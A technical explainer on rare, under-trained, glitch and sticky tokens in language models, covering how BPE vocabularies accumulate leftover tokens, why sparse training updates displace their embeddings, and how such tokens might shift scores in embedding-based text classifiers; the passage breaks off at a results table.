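# Rare and under-trained tokens: their unusual positions in embedding space and their effect on text classifiers

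## Tokens, embeddings and the classifiers that read them

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It has a fixed vocabulary of text pieces, called tokens, and a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Vocabularies range from about 30,000 tokens in older models to about 256,000 in Google's Gemma. Rare and under-trained tokens are those that appeared seldom or never in the model's training text. Tokens with related meanings usually have similar vectors, but the vectors for leftover word fragments, odd usernames and stray foreign syllables often lie away from those of related tokens because the training text contained so few examples of them.

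Many text classifiers, such as spam filters, toxicity detectors and programs that route customer messages, use the same kind of vector as input. An encoder, a neural network that turns text into vectors, computes one vector for the whole text, and the classifier computes a score from that vector alone. A strange token might therefore change a text's score without changing its meaning.

### One sentence through the pipeline

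A classifier that separates complaints from other messages might receive the message "The refund arrived late." A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into vocabulary items, might split it into five tokens, some with leading spaces: "The", " refund", " arrived", " late" and the full stop. Each token has an ID number that identifies its row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for every vocabulary item. That row is the token embedding. At this stage, " late" has the same vector as it would in "the late king".

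The encoder then mixes the five vectors. Most current encoders are transformers, whose central operation, attention, adds a weighted blend of information from other positions to each token's vector in every layer. The result is five hidden states, one per token, and the hidden state for " late" now contains some information about the refund. Zhang, Li and Okumura (2024), in *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, also distinguish the embeddings that enter a model from the hidden states that its later layers produce. Other papers use "token embedding" for both, which can obscure the fact that an odd row in the embedding matrix need not produce an odd hidden state, since several layers of mixing lie between the two.

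Pooling reduces the five hidden states to one vector z, the text embedding. The classifier turns z into a score, and a threshold turns the score into the label "complaint" or "other".

### How a vocabulary collects leftovers

Most language models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to text. The algorithm starts with single characters, joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a corpus into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. The paper's toy corpus contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times, with a dot marking the end of each word. When pairs tie, the program joins the one it counted first.

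| Merge | Pair | Count of the pair | New token | Separate uses after merge 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | 0 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | 0 |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· | 9 |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo | 0 |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low | 7 |

After five merges, the tokeniser splits "newest" into "n", "e", "w" and "est·". The pieces "es", "est" and "lo" no longer appear on their own anywhere in the corpus, but they stay in the vocabulary because BPE only adds tokens. In real English text, these three would still appear in other words, such as "lo" in "lot", but longer pieces may not. Sennrich and colleagues noticed "safeguar" in their own vocabulary, even though every occurrence in the training text had merged into "safeguard".

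*BPE Gets Picky* (Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "entucky", which hardly occurs outside "Kentucky". The paper identifies such tokens by dividing the number of times a token occurs inside a given pair by its total number of occurrences. For "es" just before the second merge, the ratio is 9/9, so the merge uses up every occurrence. For "low" before a merge with the end-of-word dot, it would be 5/7, and the two occurrences in "lower" would remain.

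These leftover tokens make up a noticeable share of real vocabularies. In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted tokens in a web corpus of roughly 171 billion tokens and looked for those that seldom stand alone and have very predictable neighbours. Across six widely used tokenisers, they flagged between 4% (BLOOM) and 10% (Gemma 3) of the tokens made of plain Latin characters. Typical cases from the Qwen models are " includ" and " tremend". They set different cut-offs for two groups of tokenisers, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking the tokenisers.

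A second source of neglected tokens, separate from merging, is a mismatch between the data used to build the tokeniser and the data used to train the model. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that developers usually build the tokeniser separately, on a smaller dataset. A string can be common in that dataset and nearly absent from the model's training data. The vocabulary of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, contains both " TheNitromeFan", which looks like a username, and its fragment " TheNitrome".

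All the models that Land and Bartolo tested use BPE. Many text encoders are based on BERT, a 2018 Google model that uses a related method, WordPiece. WordPiece also merges pairs, but it considers how frequent each piece is on its own. A third method, Unigram, starts with a large vocabulary and prunes it. Chizhov and colleagues expect WordPiece and Unigram to leave fewer leftover tokens than BPE, though both can still produce them. The percentages for BPE therefore don't apply directly to every encoder used in a classifier.

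### Input embeddings, output embeddings and the softmax

Two measurements on vectors recur throughout the subject. The length of a vector a, written ‖a‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has length 5. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a·b multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1, even though the second is twice as long as the first.

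The rows that the model looks up at the start are its input embeddings. A language model also needs vectors at the other end, where it predicts a token. There it holds a hidden state h that summarises the context and an output embedding uₖ for every token k in the vocabulary. The dot product uₖ·h is a raw score for token k, and the softmax function converts all the raw scores into probabilities:

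p(k | context) = exp(uₖ·h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·h)

With a vocabulary of only three tokens and raw scores of 2, 1 and −1, the probabilities would be about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so every prediction depends on every token's output embedding, even the embeddings of tokens that never occur. GPT-style models use this formula to predict the next token. BERT-style encoders use it during training to predict a token hidden in the middle of a text.

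A language model can use separate input and output embedding matrices (untied embeddings) or one matrix for both (tied embeddings). Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended tying because it improved prediction in the networks of the time and saved parameters. The saving can be large in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that embedding matrices hold over 73% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open research models, and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) tie their embeddings. Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 do not, and Qwen3 ties them only in its models of up to 4 billion parameters, not in those of 8 billion or more. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama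 3.2 and Gemma 3 among the small and medium models that still tie their embeddings.

A deployed text encoder uses only its input embeddings, but if they were tied to the output embeddings during training, the output side affects the classifier too. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied training run of OLMo-1B, a small open model. After fitting the best linear map between the matrices, they found that the tied matrix had a mean cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied output matrix and 0.53 with the untied input matrix. The two runs used different versions of the training data, but a comparison of GPT-Neo and Pythia, which share a training corpus, gave the same order (0.64 against 0.51). An encoder built on BERT or RoBERTa therefore probably looks up vectors shaped largely by their role in prediction.

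### From many hidden states to one text embedding

Mean pooling, the commonest choice, averages the hidden states of a text with n tokens:

z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

As an invented example with two dimensions instead of the usual hundreds, suppose the hidden states for the refund message are (0.2, 0.1), (0.9, 0.4), (0.3, 0.6), (1.1, −0.2) and (0.0, 0.1). Their average is z = (0.5, 0.2).

Averaging works only if training has prepared the encoder for it. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) measured how closely cosine similarities between sentence vectors matched the rank order of human similarity ratings, with 100 as perfect agreement. Across seven datasets, averages of BERT's hidden states scored 55, and the hidden state of the special token that BERT puts at the front of each text scored 29. Averages of GloVe vectors, an older kind of word vector that ignores context, scored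 61. BERT reached 75 after further training on sentence pairs with averaging (mean pooling) built in. Many text embeddings now in use are made with this method or a variant of it.

Last-token pooling and max pooling are alternatives to mean pooling. In a decoder, the type of model that generates text, each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the last token alone has access to the whole input. Embedding models built on decoders therefore often use the last hidden state as z; *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) gives Qwen3 Embedding as an example. Max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension, which makes it more sensitive to outliers than averaging (*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, 2026). The pooling method determines how an unusual token can affect z. Under mean pooling, the token's own hidden state enters z directly with a weight of 1/n, whereas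 under last-token pooling, a token earlier in the text can affect z only through attention.

Averaging also discards the spread of the hidden states, so one far-off hidden state and several slightly shifted ones can produce the same z. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often mean pooling gives similar vectors to texts whose hidden states have different spreads. They found modern fine-tuned encoders largely robust to this problem, because the hidden states within one text lie close together. Their texts came from Wikipedia and a web-search dataset, so the result applies to ordinary prose and doesn't show whether hidden states stay as close together when a text contains a barely trained token.

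Many applications finally rescale z to length 1, after the averaging.

### Two kinds of classifier

A linear classifier has a weight vector w, with one weight per dimension of z, and a constant b. It computes a score

s = w·z + b

and passes it through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With w = (4, −1) and b = −1, the refund message gets s = 2.0 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.8, and the logistic function gives 0.69, which one can read as a 69% probability of a complaint.

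Logistic regression is the usual way to fit w and b to labelled examples. It is also the standard test of text embeddings. *MTEB* (2022), a widely used benchmark, embeds a training set, fits a logistic regression to the vectors and scores it on new texts. Its multilingual successor, *MMTEB* (2025), uses only 8 to 16 training examples per label. The encoder stays frozen in this kind of test, as *One Embedder, Any Task* (2022) states, so the classifier cannot correct how the encoder handles an odd token.

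The other kind of classifier stores a reference vector for each class and compares z with each one. The references might be the average embedding of known complaints and that of other messages. If these are (0.8, 0.1) for complaints and (0.1, 0.7) for the rest, the refund message has cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.50. The difference, 0.47, can serve as the score. A related method looks up the labelled examples nearest to z instead of averaging each class. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) uses this nearest-neighbour method to test embeddings on tasks with up to 77 classes.

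The length of z affects the two kinds of classifier differently. If z doubles to (1.0, 0.4), both cosine similarities stay the same, while the linear score rises from 0.8 to 2.6 and the probability from 0.69 to 0.93. Rescaling z to length 1 beforehand removes this difference.

A threshold then converts the score into a label. With a threshold of 0.5 on the probability, equivalent to s = 0, the refund message counts as a complaint. If a small edit to the message moves z from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.2), the linear score falls to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60, but the label does not change. With a threshold of 0.65, the same edit would have changed the label from complaint to "other". An experiment therefore has to record both scores and labels to detect shifts that leave the label unchanged and to show which shifts change it.

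### The claim in five steps

The claim about rare tokens and classifiers is a chain, and each link can fail while the ones before it hold.

1. Some tokens are barely trained. The vocabulary contains them, but the model's training text gave it few or no occasions to learn from them.
2. Their vectors are atypical. In length, direction or distance from other tokens, their rows in the embedding matrix stand apart from most rows. Land and Bartolo rely on this to find them.
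3. The oddity reaches the text embedding. The encoder's layers might absorb it, or pooling might dilute it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, report tokens that do disturb whole-sentence vectors when someone inserts them repeatedly, though a token can do this without being rare.
4. The score responds. A shift in z at right angles to w leaves a linear score exactly where it was, however large the shift.
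5. The meaning stayed the same. Inserting " not" into a message can move the score too, and it should. The claim concerns insertions that a human reader would pass over as noise.

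## Rare, under-trained, glitch and sticky tokens told apart

Researchers call odd tokens rare, under-trained, glitch or sticky, and papers often use two of these terms interchangeably, though each describes something different. Rarity refers to how often a token appears, under-training to the state of a model's weights, glitching to a behaviour, and stickiness to an effect on the similarity between sentences. A token can fit several of these descriptions or only one. The distinction matters for classifiers because the best-known counts are of glitch tokens in text-generating models, and text encoders don't generate text.

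### What each word means

A token is rare if it has a low count in a stated corpus. The count excludes places where the same letters appear inside a longer token, so a token can be rare even when its letters are common. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a 2024 forum post, searched OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, and found the token " practitioner" in 9,942 files and the token " practition" in 13.

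A token is under-trained if training gave its vector too few informative updates, so the same token can be under-trained in one model but not in another with the same vocabulary. Land and Bartolo reserve "untrained" for tokens that clearly never occurred in the training data. Researchers can't read the number of useful updates from a finished model, so they infer it from the vector's length or direction. Land and Bartolo compared such signals with real token counts for OLMo v1.7, whose training data are public. The two rose together over the whole range of frequencies, so under-training is a matter of degree and any cut-off is a convention.

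A glitch token is one that a language model fails to handle in a simple task, such as repeating the token. Whether a token qualifies depends on the model, the prompt and the threshold for failure. The test also requires a model that can generate a response, so it can't check whether BERT, used as an encoder in a spam filter, can repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". A report of a glitch in a chat model is therefore at best indirect evidence about a classifier.

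A sticky token pulls the similarity of sentence pairs toward one fixed value when it is inserted repeatedly. As an invented example, suppose an encoder gives two unrelated sentences a similarity of 0.6 and two paraphrases 0.9. If adding the same token several times moves both values to about 0.75, the token is sticky for that encoder. This definition comes from Chen and colleagues' work on text encoders and does not refer to token counts or training.

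### Tokens that ordinary text cannot produce

Some vocabulary items never reach the model. To find them, Land and Bartolo turn each token back into its string, tokenise the string again and check whether this produces the same ID. If it doesn't, the token is unreachable. The usual causes are configuration errors and clashes between the tokens that BPE built and those that developers added by hand. In Cohere's Command R model, over 1,400 hand-added emoji tokens were unreachable and clearly untrained.

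Unreachable tokens are not always untrained. OLMo's vocabulary has more than 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, and many of them appear to have occurred in the training data. This is partly because a later version of the tokeniser software changed its behaviour.

Tokens that hold partial UTF-8 sequences are another special group. UTF-8, the standard way to store text, uses one to four bytes for each character. The letter "é" takes two, written 0xC3 and 0xA9 in base 16. A token that holds only 0xC3 doesn't correspond to any character. The byte is common in French text, but the token can still go unused if the vocabulary contains longer tokens that cover each whole character.

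Valid UTF-8 never contains the byte 0xF5, so a token for it has a count of zero in any correctly encoded corpus. Land and Bartolo use tokens like this as a reference for what an untrained vector looks like. They left tokens for partial UTF-8 sequences out of their repetition test because these are hard to put into a prompt, so they classify the 0xF5 token as untrained but don't call it a glitch token.

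### The definitions on six cases

The table applies the definitions to six cases. Nearly all the file counts are from OpenWebText, and "confirmed" means the model failed Land and Bartolo's repetition test.

| Case | Count of the token | State of the vector | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 0 files | Under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 | Confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2, not in GPT-2 |
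| " TheNitrome" | 0 files | Under-trained in GPT-2 | Confirmed in GPT-2 |
| " volunte" | 34 files | No measurement | GPT-2 handles it normally |
| "lucrarea" | Depends on the corpus | Depends on the model | No test |
| Byte 0xF5 | 0 in any valid text | Untrained | No test |
| "newwest" (toy tokeniser) | No rare token in it | Does not apply | Does not apply |

" SolidGoldMagikarp" is apparently a Reddit username. GPT-2, GPT-J (an open model from 2021) and Phi-2 (a small Microsoft model) use the same tokeniser, so all three have the token, but Land and Bartolo confirmed it in only two of them. OpenWebText only approximates GPT-2's training data, which may have contained the name a few times. Whatever the explanation, it makes little sense to call " SolidGoldMagikarp" a glitch token without naming a model.

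" volunte" is a fragment of "volunteer" that GPT-2's tokeniser now produces mostly for misspellings. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that GPT-2 has no trouble with it, but does with " practition" (13 files) and "ortunately" (14 files). A handful of tokens in two models can't settle whether there is a threshold in the number of files, or where it lies. The GPT-2 results alone would suggest one between 14 and 34 files, but " petertodd", another username, appears in 29 files and is one of the best-known glitch tokens in GPT-3.

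The Romanian word "lucrarea" means "the work" or "the paper". It can become a single token if a tokeniser's corpus includes enough Romanian. The token is ordinary in Romanian text but rare in English text, so a model trained only on English would have almost no occasion to learn it. A Romanian reader would not dismiss the word as noise, which matters for any claim that inserting it leaves a text's meaning unchanged. Its frequency in either language doesn't determine whether it is sticky, which has to be tested in an experiment with sentence pairs.

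Misspellings are the trickiest case because they come in two kinds. GPT-2's tokeniser splits " practitionerr" into the rare token " practition" and "err". It applies merges in the order it learned them, and it learned "err" (token 8,056) long before " practitioner" (token 32,110). So "err" forms first and uses up the "er" that " practitioner" would have needed.

Other misspellings contain no rare tokens. The toy tokeniser with five merges from the previous section would split "newwest" into "n", "e", "w", "w" and "est·". These tokens are all frequent in the toy corpus, with counts of 6, 8, 9, 9 and 9, but the sequence is new because "w" never follows "w" there. A real misspelling such as "teh" can also split into short pieces that occur in many other words. An experiment that adds typing errors to texts may therefore not test the effect of rare tokens, so its designers need to check how the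 tokeniser splits the errors.

### How barely trained tokens get in

" TheNitrome" is left over from merging, like "es" and "lo" in the toy corpus. GPT-2 numbers its tokens in the order BPE created them, and " TheNitrome" is 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* points out that these consecutive numbers suggest the shorter string hardly ever occurred outside the longer one. Even a training corpus full of comments by TheNitromeFan would therefore have taught the model nothing about " TheNitrome".

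The longer token, " TheNitromeFan", could by contrast have been used often, but it never appears in OpenWebText. This is the mismatch between the tokeniser's corpus and the model's training data. Land and Bartolo traced several examples of it to their sources. The developers of StarCoder2, an open model for programming code, published the data for its tokeniser. In that data, a single document that repeated a long run of placeholder Latin had produced several tokens, and one file of Wordle solutions had produced "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for a Swiss German dialect. BPE counts occurrences, not documents, so one repetitive file can be enough to create a token.

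Errors in preparing the text also create under-trained tokens. The vocabulary of Yi, a Chinese-English model, contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", perhaps because the code for a line break, "\n", lost its backslash. GPT-2's tokens for the tab and the carriage return look untrained, which suggests that its developers cleaned the training text differently from the text that users type.

Land and Bartolo's counts also allow a rough natural experiment on the mismatch between tokeniser and training corpus, because several models share a tokeniser but were trained on different corpora. For each model, they took the 2% of tokens whose vectors looked most under-trained and tested them with prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt.

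| Tokeniser | Model | Candidates | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 999 | 49 | 4.9% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 | 6.7% |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 999 | 103 | 10.3% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 | 20.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 | 1.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 | 1.4% |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 993 | 178 | 17.9% |

The GPT-NeoX tokeniser and the models GPT-NeoX and Pythia were all trained on the Pile. OLMo reuses the tokeniser with a few added items but was trained on other text, and it has about thirteen times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as Pythia. Because the vocabularies are nearly identical, leftover merges alone can't explain the difference.

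The comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-J is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, unlike GPT-J, so Land and Bartolo had to pick the candidates with different measures. GPT-J is also far larger than GPT-2 Medium. Pythia 6.7B and OLMo 7B are a better pair because they are close in size and neither ties its embeddings, although they still differ in other training settings.

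Some bad tokens remain even when the two corpora match. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, they include "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", which look like leftovers from "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit".

The vocabulary and the corpus don't fully determine how many tokens are under-trained. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B share a tokeniser, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 of 5,117 candidates as under-trained in the smaller model and 800 in the larger. They confirmed 306 in Command R and 75 in the larger Command R+. Larger models may learn more from a few examples, or they may have trained on more text.

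### From 133 weird tokens to a sixth of the vocabulary

The subject became widely known through a chance discovery. In January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins were grouping GPT-2 and GPT-J tokens with similar vectors when they repeatedly found the same strange strings near the centres of unrelated groups (*SolidGoldMagikarp II*). When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat these strings, it often produced evasions, insults or other words. For instance, when asked to repeat "GoldMagikarp", it answered that the user had said "senal", a fragment of "arsenal".

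Their search produced 374 candidates. They considered 133 "truly weird", by a definition they admit is fuzzy. ChatGPT and GPT-3 could not both easily repeat the other 241 in isolation, though usually at least one of them could. This group includes " outnumbered", an ordinary English word, so a model's failure to repeat a token on some prompts is poor evidence that the token is rare.

A more controlled test showed three models three examples of correct repetition and then gave them one of 85 anomalous tokens to repeat. GPT-2 small repeated 21% of the tokens, GPT-2 XL 51% and GPT-J 20%. Given 100 random nonsense strings instead, GPT-J copied all of them and GPT-2 small copied 89. A nonsense string normally splits into several ordinary tokens, so it is a rare sequence, like "newwest". Both models had presumably never seen these strings, so their success is good evidence that the failures come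 from single tokens the models had hardly seen, not from the strangeness of the text.

Land and Bartolo replaced the fuzzy definition with their 1% rule and typically found that between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained. Two years later, in *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) classed 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary as glitch tokens. They asked the model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and classed it as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. The table shows how the share changes with the test. The first row is for Llama 3, which has the same vocabulary size as Llama 3.1.

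| Test | Tokens that fail | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% on repetition prompts (Land and Bartolo) | 556 | 0.4% |
| Repetition (Tang and colleagues) | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Repetition or spelling (Tang and colleagues) | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Repetition, spelling or length (Tang and colleagues) | 22,026 | 17.2% |

The added tasks roughly double the count, but they don't explain the much larger jump from 0.4% to 9.1%, because both of those figures come from repetition. One possible reason for the jump is that Land and Bartolo tested only 2% of the vocabulary, so their share could not have exceeded 2%. This limit probably matters less than it seems, because when they tested nearly all of OLMo's tokens, the number confirmed rose only from 175 to 191.

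The pass mark probably explains more of the difference between the two studies' results. One of Land and Bartolo's prompts contains the tested token 39 times before the model has to produce it, and a token with a 5% probability still passes. Tang and colleagues ask once, take the model's most likely answer and require a byte-for-byte match. A dropped leading space could be enough to fail, and Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop leading spaces from normal tokens too. Tang and colleagues also test the partial UTF-8 sequences that the earlier study left out, and they use an instruction-tuned version of the model.

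Spelling and counting raise another doubt because a language model receives ID numbers instead of letters, so it can use a word correctly and still miscount its characters. About a quarter of the 22,026 tokens fail only the length task. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes that task, so the failures are not just a general weakness at counting. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the failing tokens are under-trained. Their 17% measures unreliable behaviour. Land and Bartolo's range is a safer estimate of how many tokens have barely trained vectors, though it is probably low because they deliberately chose a strict threshold.

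### Are they still there?

New tokenisers tend to replace old glitch tokens with new ones, so a list of glitch tokens from one generation of models is of little use for the next. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many strings such as " ForCanBeConverted". GPT-4o has a larger vocabulary and new problem tokens, several of them apparently from Chinese advertisements. Some fragments that caused problems for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had no effect on the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokeniser.

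*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes an exploration in which the two Chinese models were told to repeat a string and nothing else. The token " Nameeee" came out variously as an emoji or a mathematical expression. OpenAI released the weights of another model, GPT-oss, the same year. A Hacker News commenter quoted fi-le's *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* as counting about 936 tokens in that model with very short vectors, probably because they never occurred in training. If the count is right, it is evidence of under-training, but it doesn't show how the model behaves with those tokens.

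Tang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence for 2026, with tests on ten models including Gemma 4, Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8 and GLM-4.7-Flash. On their three tasks, Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest share of glitch tokens, 11.9%, and the older Mistral-7B had the highest, 19.5%. On repetition alone, the share for Qwen3.8-27B falls to 6.8%. Larger models again did better than smaller ones with the same vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-70B, 12.4% of tokens failed, compared with 17.2% in the 8B version. In one example that could easily come up in practice, a model asked about "fort awesome" described an icon library, but when asked about "fortawesome", a single token, it described a game about building forts.

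The same preprint claims that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but its evidence for this is thin. For GPT-6, it cites a user's bug report about an endless repetition loop, which can have other causes. For Opus 5, it cites *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post about the prompt "see the below" followed by a dash. Claude apparently continues this unfinished prompt as if it were writing the user's text. The words in the prompt are all common, and the post does not identify any unusual token.

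## Why few training updates leave a token in an unusual position

In each training step, a model predicts some text, and an optimiser (the rule that turns errors into adjustments) changes the model's weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Common tokens receive millions of informative adjustments, while a token like " TheNitrome" receives almost none. Its vectors can still move, because each step adjusts every token's vector in the output matrix. Where a rare token's vector ends up depends on whether it is in the input or the output matrix, whether the model uses the same matrix for both, and which optimiser is used.

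### Input embeddings change only when their token occurs

The usual training loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The gradient of the loss for a given vector lists how fast the loss rises as each entry of the vector grows. The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves the vector against its gradient, scaled by a small learning rate η:

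new vector = old vector − η × gradient

An input embedding affects a prediction only when the model looks it up. If a token is absent from the batch (the texts used in one training step), changing its embedding would not change the loss, so the embedding's gradient is zero. A token that never occurs in training therefore keeps its initial random vector.

Weight decay can shrink an input embedding row even when the row receives no gradient. Many developers multiply the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. For example, with η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.99999. An unseen token's row would keep 37% of its length after 100,000 steps and 5% after 300,000, still pointing in its random starting direction. Rows of common tokens decay at the same rate, but gradient updates counteract this. An unseen token's row therefore ends up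 as a random vector of ordinary length or a very short one, depending on the training settings rather than on how the token is used.

Input rows move slowly even when they receive gradients. Lopardo and colleagues found that in the untied version of OLMo-1B, after 20,000 training steps, the input rows had a mean cosine similarity of 0.87 with their starting vectors, compared with 0.56 for the output rows. After 10,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens, nearly all input rows still had lengths between about 0.8 and 1.0, so a rare token's input row would hardly have stood out by its length.

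### Output embeddings change at every step

For a hidden state h and a correct token t, the softmax formula turns the loss into

L = −uₜ·h + log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·h)

To get the gradient for the output embedding of any token v, differentiate both terms. The second term contributes pᵥh for every token in the vocabulary. The first contributes −h, but only if v is the correct token. So the gradient is

- (pᵥ − 1)h if v is the correct token
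- pᵥh if it is not

SGD moves the correct token's row toward h, because pᵥ − 1 is negative, and moves every other row away from h. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) uses the same formula and credits it to a 2021 paper by Biś, Podkorytov and Liu.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, whose output rows all start at (0, 0), so each has a probability of 1/3. The hidden state is h = (1, 0), the learning rate is 0.3 and A is correct. A's row moves by −0.3 × (1/3 − 1) = +0.2 along h, and the rows of B and C move by −0.3 × 1/3 = −0.1. The probabilities are now about 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. In a second step with the same h, B is correct.

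| Token | Start | After step 1 (A correct) | After step 2 (B correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| B | 0 | −0.10 | +0.11 |
| C | 0 | −0.10 | −0.19 |

The numbers are positions along h. Training pushes A back when B is the correct token, and B back when A is, but each recovers when it is correct itself. C never recovers because it is never the correct token.

Real hidden states differ from one context to the next. If h alternates between (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) and C's probability stays near 1/3, C moves by (−0.1, −0.05) and then by (−0.1, +0.05). These updates add up to (−0.2, 0) because the differences between the contexts cancel and only the part they share accumulates. A token that is never correct therefore drifts away from the direction that hidden states share. If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, the updates would largely cancel.

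Unseen tokens all drift in the same direction. Under SGD, those with equal probabilities receive the same push, so their rows would move as a group and keep their initial random spacing. Weight decay would shrink that spacing while the shared push continued.

The push on each incorrect token is tiny in a realistic vocabulary. With 50,000 equally likely tokens, the correct row in the example would move by about 0.3 and each of the others by 0.000006, so being correct once in 50,000 positions would be enough to cancel the drift. More generally, *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) explains that a token's score stops drifting under SGD once its average predicted probability matches its frequency in the data. A very rare token reaches this point at a very low score. A token that never appears in the data never reaches it, and its drift only slows down as pᵥ shrinks.

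### Tied embeddings combine the two effects

In a model with tied embeddings, the input and output gradients for a token are added together in the same row. A token that never appears in training gets no input gradient, so apart from weight decay, its row is updated only by predictions in which it was a wrong answer. When a user later types that token, the model looks up a vector that training adjusted only to make the token less likely to be predicted.

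Lopardo and colleagues traced about 70% of the gradient signal for the whole tied matrix in the first 1,000 steps of OLMo-1B to the output side. They also trained a version with the input gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, the tied matrix's similarity to an untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to an untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from one run per setting.

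The same derivation applies to BERT, although only the positions of masked tokens supply an h. Each of these positions still pushes every row. During the later training on sentence pairs, the model no longer predicts vocabulary items, so this push stops and only tokens that occur in the sentence pairs receive gradients. The row of a token that doesn't occur there should therefore stay where the original training left it, apart from weight decay, while the layers that take it as input continue to change.

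### From drifting tokens to a narrow cone

Researchers began studying the drift of rare tokens as part of a larger problem, which Gao, He and colleagues (2019) named in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They observed that in models with tied embeddings, especially those trained on large datasets, most word embeddings end up in a narrow cone, which limits how much the vectors can express. This is a case of anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, summarise the proposed cause as unused and rare tokens pushing all the representations away from the origin in one direction.

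In that argument, the gradient formula establishes that rare tokens drift whenever hidden states have a direction in common, but not that this drift narrows the whole space, including the common tokens. In the three-token example, A and B ended up on the opposite side of the origin from C. A model could in principle have a group of displaced rare tokens next to a well-spread set of common ones.

Gao and colleagues also proposed cosine regularisation as a remedy. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that it is insufficient, because the embeddings can still degenerate under certain conditions. Cosine regularisation acts on all embeddings alike, so it can't show whether the rare ones cause the degeneration.

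### What happened when researchers froze the rare tokens

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested the second claim in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*. They trained a six-layer transformer on WikiText-103 (about 103 million words) and divided the vocabulary by frequency into 30% frequent, 50% medium and 20% rare tokens. During normal training, the rare group separated from the other embeddings first, and the other groups began to degenerate afterwards. This order suggests, but doesn't prove, that the rare tokens caused the others to degenerate, so they trained the model again with the rare group's embeddings frozen at their starting values throughout.

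The isotropy measure runs from 0 to 1. For each direction c in a fixed set derived from the embedding matrix, it adds up exp(c·w) over all embeddings w in the group. It then divides the smallest sum by the largest. Vectors spread evenly around the origin score close to 1, and vectors crowded to one side score much lower. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

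| Measure | Training | Frequent | Medium | Rare | All |
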